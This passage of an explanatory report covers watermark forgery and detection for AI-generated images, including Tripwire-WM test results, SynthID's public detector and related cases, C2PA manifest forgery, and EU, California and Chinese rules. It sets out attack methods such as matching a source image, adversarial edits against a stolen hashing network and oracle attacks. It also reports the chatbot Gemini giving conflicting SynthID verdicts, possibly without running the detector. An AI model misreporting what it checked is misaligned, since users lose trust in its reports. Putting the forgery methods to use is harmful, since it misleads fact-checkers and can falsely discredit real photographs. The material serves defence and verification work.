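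To check an image, the detector reads the serial number from the signs and the stored summary from the sizes. It then runs the hashing network on the image to produce a new summary and compares it with the stored one. If a forger has moved the watermark from Alice's diving cat to the moon landing photograph, the stored summary still describes a diving cat, so the detector reports a forgery. The serial number then helps the service find the source image. If damage has made the stored summary unreadable, the detector normally reports the image as unverified.

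The table shows results for MS-COCO prompts when the forger had the service's own model, Stable Diffusion 2.1.

| Watermark | Defence | Imprinted forgeries accepted | Reprompted forgeries accepted | Genuine images accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRC | None | 99.0% | 95.6% | 100% |
| PRC | G-Cos | 97.0% | 72.9% | 99.3% |
| PRC | SemBind | 17.0% | 16.9% | 100% |
| PRC | Tripwire-WM | 0% | 1.4% | 99.6% |
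| Gaussian Shading++ | None | 100% | 96.9% | 100% |
| Gaussian Shading++ | G-Cos | 98.0% | 76.3% | 99.7% |
| Gaussian Shading++ | SemBind | 55.0% | 46.2% | 99.9% |
| Gaussian Shading++ | Tripwire-WM | 0% | 1.8% | 99.0% |

Tripwire-WM flagged all the imprinted forgeries and about 94% of the reprompted ones as forged. Each imprinting result comes from 100 attempts, so the true acceptance rate for imprinted forgeries could still be around 3%.

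SemBind does better when the forger has a different model. Its developers report near-perfect protection against imprinting with Stable Diffusion 1.5. Wang and colleagues found that 1% of those forgeries passed with PRC, but 18% with Gaussian Shading++.

Tripwire-WM also accepted at least 85.5% of genuine images after blurring, compression and other processing, and wrongly reported at most 1% as forged. SemBind was less robust. In the worst case, it cut the pass rate for blurred genuine images from 84% to 60%.

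### When the forgery resembles its source

Content binding works only if a forged image shows something different from the image its watermark was copied from. Tripwire-WM's summary can distinguish a dog from a cat, but not one dog from another. A forger could therefore copy the watermark from a picture of one dog to a picture of another without creating a mismatch.

Wang and colleagues saw this effect with a second set of prompts less like the captions used to train the hashing network. Tripwire-WM accepted 10.0–13.4% of reprompted forgeries in that test. When the forger used the service's own model, the rate was 4% for the least similar tenth of prompt pairs and 24–27% for the most similar tenth.

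A forger can exploit this by choosing the source image. Someone who wants to discredit a real photograph of a politician at a lectern could ask the service for a picture of a similar scene, then imprint that picture's watermark onto the photograph. The 0% result for imprinting doesn't cover a forger who matches the source to the cover image. As with the noise-image attack on post-hoc watermarks, the forgery could be traced to the forger only if the watermark identifies accounts.

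### What Tripwire-WM costs and what it must keep secret

Generating a draft first doubles the work. Wang and colleagues' method took 6.0 seconds per image instead of 3.0, and SemBind also generates each image twice. Checking an image takes about 20 seconds, nearly all of it spent on inversion.

To prevent forgery, *CSGuard* makes generation harder to reverse, but Wang and colleagues object that such methods alter the noise or the image and so lose undetectability.

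Tripwire-WM's hashing network must also stay secret. A forger who obtains it can make small pixel changes that bring the forgery's summary close to the stored one. In tests on PRC, this got 82.6% of reprompted forgeries accepted. A forger who knew only which three image-recognition networks the hashing network was built on got 60.2% accepted, while guessing one of the three got at most 9.2% accepted.

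Wang and colleagues tried an extra check that lightly cleans the image with a diffusion model and tests whether the image's summary changes. The check stopped all of these attacks, but the researchers had not designed the attacks to get around it. Their security tests also assume that the forger can't query the detector. A forger with unlimited access could use the detector's answers to learn how the secret network behaves, so they say a public version would have to limit queries.

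## Deciding what a positive detection may be used for

Since October 7, 2026, anyone has been able to check an image, video or audio file for SynthID, Google's watermark, on a free public website. *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally* (Kohli, 2026) presents the site as a way to identify content made with Google's AI or its partners' tools. *Google opens SynthID detector* (The News International, 2026) lists those partners as OpenAI, Nvidia and Kakao. *Google's SynthID AI content detector expands globally* (Romero, 2026) reported that the detector would "soon" work with Apple's models. OpenAI joined in May, according to *Google's SynthID watermark just debunked its first high-profile deepfake* (The Next Web). OpenAI adds the watermark to its images along with metadata containing a cryptographically signed record of their origin.

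Companies can share SynthID because it works on finished images from any generator. Gowal and colleagues explain that the watermark can also carry a hidden message that distinguishes between sources. But sharing SynthID gives forgers more services to collect watermarked images from.

### Successes and false flags

In July 2026, a picture of Senator Mitch McConnell in a hospital bed spread on social media. eWeek's *Google SynthID Helped Expose a Viral McConnell Deepfake* (2026) reports that fact-checkers at Snopes found a SynthID watermark in it and exposed it as a fake. The watermark survived even though people had taken screenshots of the picture and shared them across several platforms.

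The detector has also flagged pictures that may be real. On October 21, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact (2026) reported that the detector had labelled five images shared by politicians as "made or edited" with AI, although the people who posted them said they were not. Google updated the tool after the investigation. An error rate can't be calculated from these five cases alone, and the denials don't prove that the pictures are unaltered.

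Someone may honestly deny using AI on an image that a detector correctly flags. According to Google's *We're bringing SynthID to Reimagine in Magic Editor* (2025), Google Photos adds the SynthID watermark to pictures edited with one of its generative tools, though it may miss very small edits. Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026) note in *Media Integrity and Authentication*, a Microsoft report, that some photo apps apply AI touch-ups without the user realising. A flag could also be false because of a chance match, a software fault or a forged watermark. Full Fact presents its cases as a detector flagging apparently real images, not as watermark forgeries.

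The Intercept's *Google's AI Detection Tool Can't Decide* describes another confusing case, from January 2026. The White House had posted a picture of the activist Nekima Levy Armstrong crying during her arrest. Reporters asked Google's chatbot, Gemini, to check it for SynthID and got three different answers:

- The first was that Google's AI had probably generated or modified the picture.
- The second was that it was an authentic photograph. This answer didn't mention SynthID at all.
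- The third was that SynthID showed the picture was not made with Google AI.

The White House didn't dispute that it had posted an altered picture, so the open question is whether the picture contained Google's watermark. Google's staff could not reproduce the first answer and did not explain it. The Intercept points out that outsiders couldn't tell whether the first answer was a false positive or the third a false negative. The chatbot may have given the second answer without running the detector, which is a risk whenever people use a detector through a chatbot.

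In *Warning*, written for the fact-checking site Lead Stories in July, Schenk (2026) identified a fault in Gemini's checks. When someone checked several files in one chat, Gemini could repeat the first file's result for the later ones. Google said on July 16 that it had fixed the problem. This fault doesn't clearly explain the January case, where files in the same chat got different results.

### A disputed claim of forgery

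In April 2026, a software developer claimed to have reverse-engineered SynthID and to be able to strip its watermark from images or insert it into others. Weatherbed's *Has Google's AI watermarking system been reverse-engineered?*, published in The Verge, reported that Google called the claim untrue. But the Google spokesperson's statement addresses only removal: "It is incorrect to say this tool can systematically remove SynthID watermarks."

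Weatherbed, who had not tried the tool, concluded that SynthID did not appear to be so broken that unskilled people could add or remove the watermark. The developer admitted to confusing the detector rather than removing the watermark completely. The article includes no test of whether Google's detector accepts an inserted watermark. The forgery claim is therefore unproven, and Google's statement doesn't refute it.

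Gowal and colleagues at Google write that attackers may alter images to cause false positives, and that a perfectly secure watermark may be infeasible. They aim instead to make attacks as difficult as possible, and consider it sufficient to resist attackers who have limited information and computing power.

Attackers can also learn from a public detector's results. Young and colleagues call this an "oracle attack" and recommend extra safeguards, such as multiple watermarks or unique keys, before a company opens its detector to the public.

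### How forgery changes the meaning of a detection

In an invented example, a fact-checking team receives 1,000 disputed images, of which 200 are watermarked AI images and 800 are real photographs. The detector finds all 200 genuine watermarks. The table shows the results if attackers forge watermarks onto 40 of the real photographs and the detector accepts every forgery.

| Forged watermarks | False-positive rate | Real photographs flagged, on average | Share of detections that are wrong |
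|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.8 | 0.4% |
| 40 | 1 in 1,000 | 40.8 | 17% |
| 40 | 1 in a million | 40.0 | 17% |

With 40 forgeries, about 40 of 240 detections are wrong, and lowering the false-positive rate a thousandfold hardly changes this. The share of wrong detections depends on how many forgeries there are compared with genuine watermarked images. If only 20 of the disputed images had genuine watermarks, the same 40 forgeries would make up two-thirds of all detections.

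Forgeries are probably also more common among disputed images than across a whole platform, because a forger has more to gain from discrediting an important photograph. A platform that finds few forgeries in a random sample of uploads can't assume the same rate for the images people ask it to investigate.

### Misleading results from genuine watermarks

Young and colleagues use the term "reversal attack" for a deception that makes real content look synthetic or synthetic content look real. Some of these attacks don't require a forged watermark.

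In one example, an attacker uploads a real photograph to an AI image editor and makes a trivial change, such as erasing a small detail. The editor correctly adds a watermark and a signed record of the edit. A checking tool that reads only the watermark may then report that the picture is AI-generated or modified, and viewers may conclude that the event it shows never happened. Neither an unforgeable watermark nor content binding would prevent this, because the watermark is genuine and is on the picture it was made for. The proposed remedy is to show viewers the original picture and mark where the edit was, so they can judge whether the edit matters.

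An attacker can also use a generator to make a close imitation of a real photograph. When a detector correctly identifies the imitation as synthetic, the attacker presents that result as evidence that the original is synthetic too. Young and colleagues describe this attack for classifiers that look for general signs of AI generation, but it would work just as well with a watermark detector. A checker therefore needs to know exactly which file produced a result.

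### Forged camera records

Signed metadata can be used to deceive in the other direction. Under the main standard, C2PA, a camera or program attaches a record called a manifest to the file, describing how the picture was made and edited. The manifest contains a hash, a short code calculated from the file's exact contents, and the signer signs it with a secret key. A checking tool verifies the signature, looks for the signer on a list of trusted signers and compares the hash with the file. If everything matches, the file has not changed since signing, but the signer could still have made a false claim.

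In Young and colleagues' example, an attacker removes the watermark and manifest from an AI-generated image, then signs the image with a certificate stolen from someone's device and adds a claim that a camera took it. Checking tools may accept this record until someone reports the theft and the operators of the trusted list withdraw the certificate.

Ordinary computers are especially vulnerable because their owners control the software and can make it sign false claims. Current phones are easier to secure. Version 2.3 of C2PA gives certificates different security levels, so checking tools could treat records from poorly protected devices with more caution.

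### Microsoft's conditions for high confidence

Young and colleagues examined how signed metadata, watermarks and fingerprints could work together. A fingerprint is a compact summary of an image that a company stores so that it can recognise similar images later. They assumed that a service generates and signs its images on secure servers, and listed 60 possible combinations of results. Only 20 gave high confidence, and these all fall under two conditions:

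- The file has a valid manifest from a trusted signer, and the hash matches the file.
- The file has a watermark that leads to a manifest in the company's records, and the hash in that manifest matches the file.

In the second case, the watermark helps the checker find a manifest that someone has stripped from the file, but the checker's confidence comes from the matching hash. Suppose a forger moves the watermark from Alice's diving cat to the moon landing photograph. The watermark leads to the cat's manifest, but the hash doesn't match the photograph, so the check fails.

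The same check also fails for many legitimate copies. Compressing, resizing or taking a screenshot of an AI-generated image changes the file, so the hash no longer matches. By this standard, the watermark in a screenshot of the fake McConnell picture would give only a low-confidence result, even though that watermark helped fact-checkers reach the right answer.

Young and colleagues suggest that public tools show only high-confidence results and that companies give trained investigators access to the weaker ones. This would protect many people from false accusations, but the public would see fewer correct detections. They expect advanced attackers, such as those working for states, to be able to undermine all three methods, even when the methods are combined.

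### What the law requires

From August 2, 2026, Article 50 of the EU AI Act requires providers of generative AI to mark their output, as far as technically feasible, in a machine-readable way so that others can detect it as AI-generated or manipulated. Young and colleagues give the maximum fine as 3% of global revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

A voluntary Code of Practice, dated June 10, 2026, offers providers a way to comply. It combines signed metadata with an imperceptible watermark and makes fingerprinting and logging optional, so a company can follow the Code without keeping the log that could clear someone like Alice. A regulator should ask whether a provider that claims its watermark is robust has tested it against forgery as well as removal.

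The California AI Transparency Act, as Young and colleagues summarised it in January 2026, also addresses removal. From August 2026, providers must include a hidden disclosure that is "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove", as far as technically feasible. They must also offer a public tool that detects their content, and a forger could use that tool to test forgeries. From January 2027, large platforms must look for provenance data in widely adopted formats and tell users about it. These duties apply to companies, and none forbids an outsider from forging a mark.

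Young and colleagues worry that the platform rules could backfire. Some widely adopted formats are unsigned, so anyone can change the date or camera details in them. A platform that displays this information would make a false record more credible.

China's rules on "deep synthesis", its term for AI-generated and AI-edited media, prohibit deleting, altering or concealing the required labels. Its newer labelling measures, in force since September 2025, also prohibit malicious forgery of labels. This ban may deter some forgers and gives victims a basis for complaint, but anyone checking an image still has to work out whether its mark is forged.

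### How much weight a watermark deserves

Tom Goldstein, a co-author of the Tree-Ring paper, defended imperfect watermarks as harm reduction in TRAILS's *Researchers Tested AI Watermarks—and Broke All of Them*, an article about the 2023 attacks. He argued that sophisticated attackers will evade watermarks, but that watermarks can still catch fakes made with less care. The McConnell case fits this argument. Watermarks also complement signed metadata, because they can survive a screenshot that strips the metadata.

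Soheil Feizi, who co-wrote the Saberi paper on attacks against watermarks, doubted in the same article that watermarking was a good use of companies' resources. Ziv (2026) objects more broadly in *Why AI Watermarks and Detectors Could Backfire* that these tools may leave people worse off by giving them false confidence in content marked as genuine. Laws that require AI companies to mark their images could add to this problem, because people may then assume that an unmarked image is real and that a marked one needs no further investigation.

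Goldstein's argument works better for missed watermarks than for forged ones. When a detector misses a fake, people are no worse off than without one, as long as nobody treats the result as proof that the image is real. But a forged watermark creates a false accusation that would not otherwise exist.

A checker should therefore require more evidence when a wrong detection would do more harm. A detection alone is enough reason to send an image to a human reviewer. It is also enough for a public label such as "SynthID watermark detected", which is true even if someone forged the watermark, but not for "AI-generated", which may be false. Nor is it enough to suspend an account, accuse a photographer of deception or name the user who supposedly made a harmful picture.

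### A procedure for handling a detection

A platform or fact-checker should take these steps before making an accusation:

1. Save the exact file and record which tool produced the result, when, and in what words. Repeat the check in a new session with only that file, using the detector directly rather than a chatbot if possible. The Intercept had not kept the wording of its first question, which made the conflicting answers harder to investigate.
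2. Check the signed metadata. Confirm that the signature is valid, the signer is still trusted and the hash matches the file. Then read what the record says about editing, because a small AI edit to a real photograph is different from a fully generated picture.
3. Look for the original file. Ask the photographer for the unedited version and for other pictures taken at the same time, and compare them with the version that triggered the detection. If only a later copy has the watermark, find out who made that copy and which apps they used.
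4. Ask the AI company to check its generation log. If the watermark identifies a particular image, compare that image with the disputed one. A completely different picture points to forgery. A similar one needs closer examination, because a forger may have chosen a matching source image or uploaded the real photograph for a small edit. If the log contains no matching image, this helps the accused only if the log is reasonably complete.
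5. Show the accused person the evidence and give them time to respond. They may have original files, know about an automatic edit or be able to show that someone else used their account. A denial doesn't settle the matter, but neither does the detection.
6. Publish only what the evidence supports. If the checks disagree or the company has no log, say that the detector found a watermark and that its origin is unconfirmed.

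If the detector finds no watermark, that isn't evidence that the image is real. The image may come from a generator that doesn't add one, or someone may have removed the watermark. Missing signed metadata doesn't show that a photograph is fake either. Young and colleagues point out that people who record human rights abuses may not have cameras or phones that can sign their pictures, so a checker has to judge those pictures from other evidence, such as witnesses, location and other footage of the same event.
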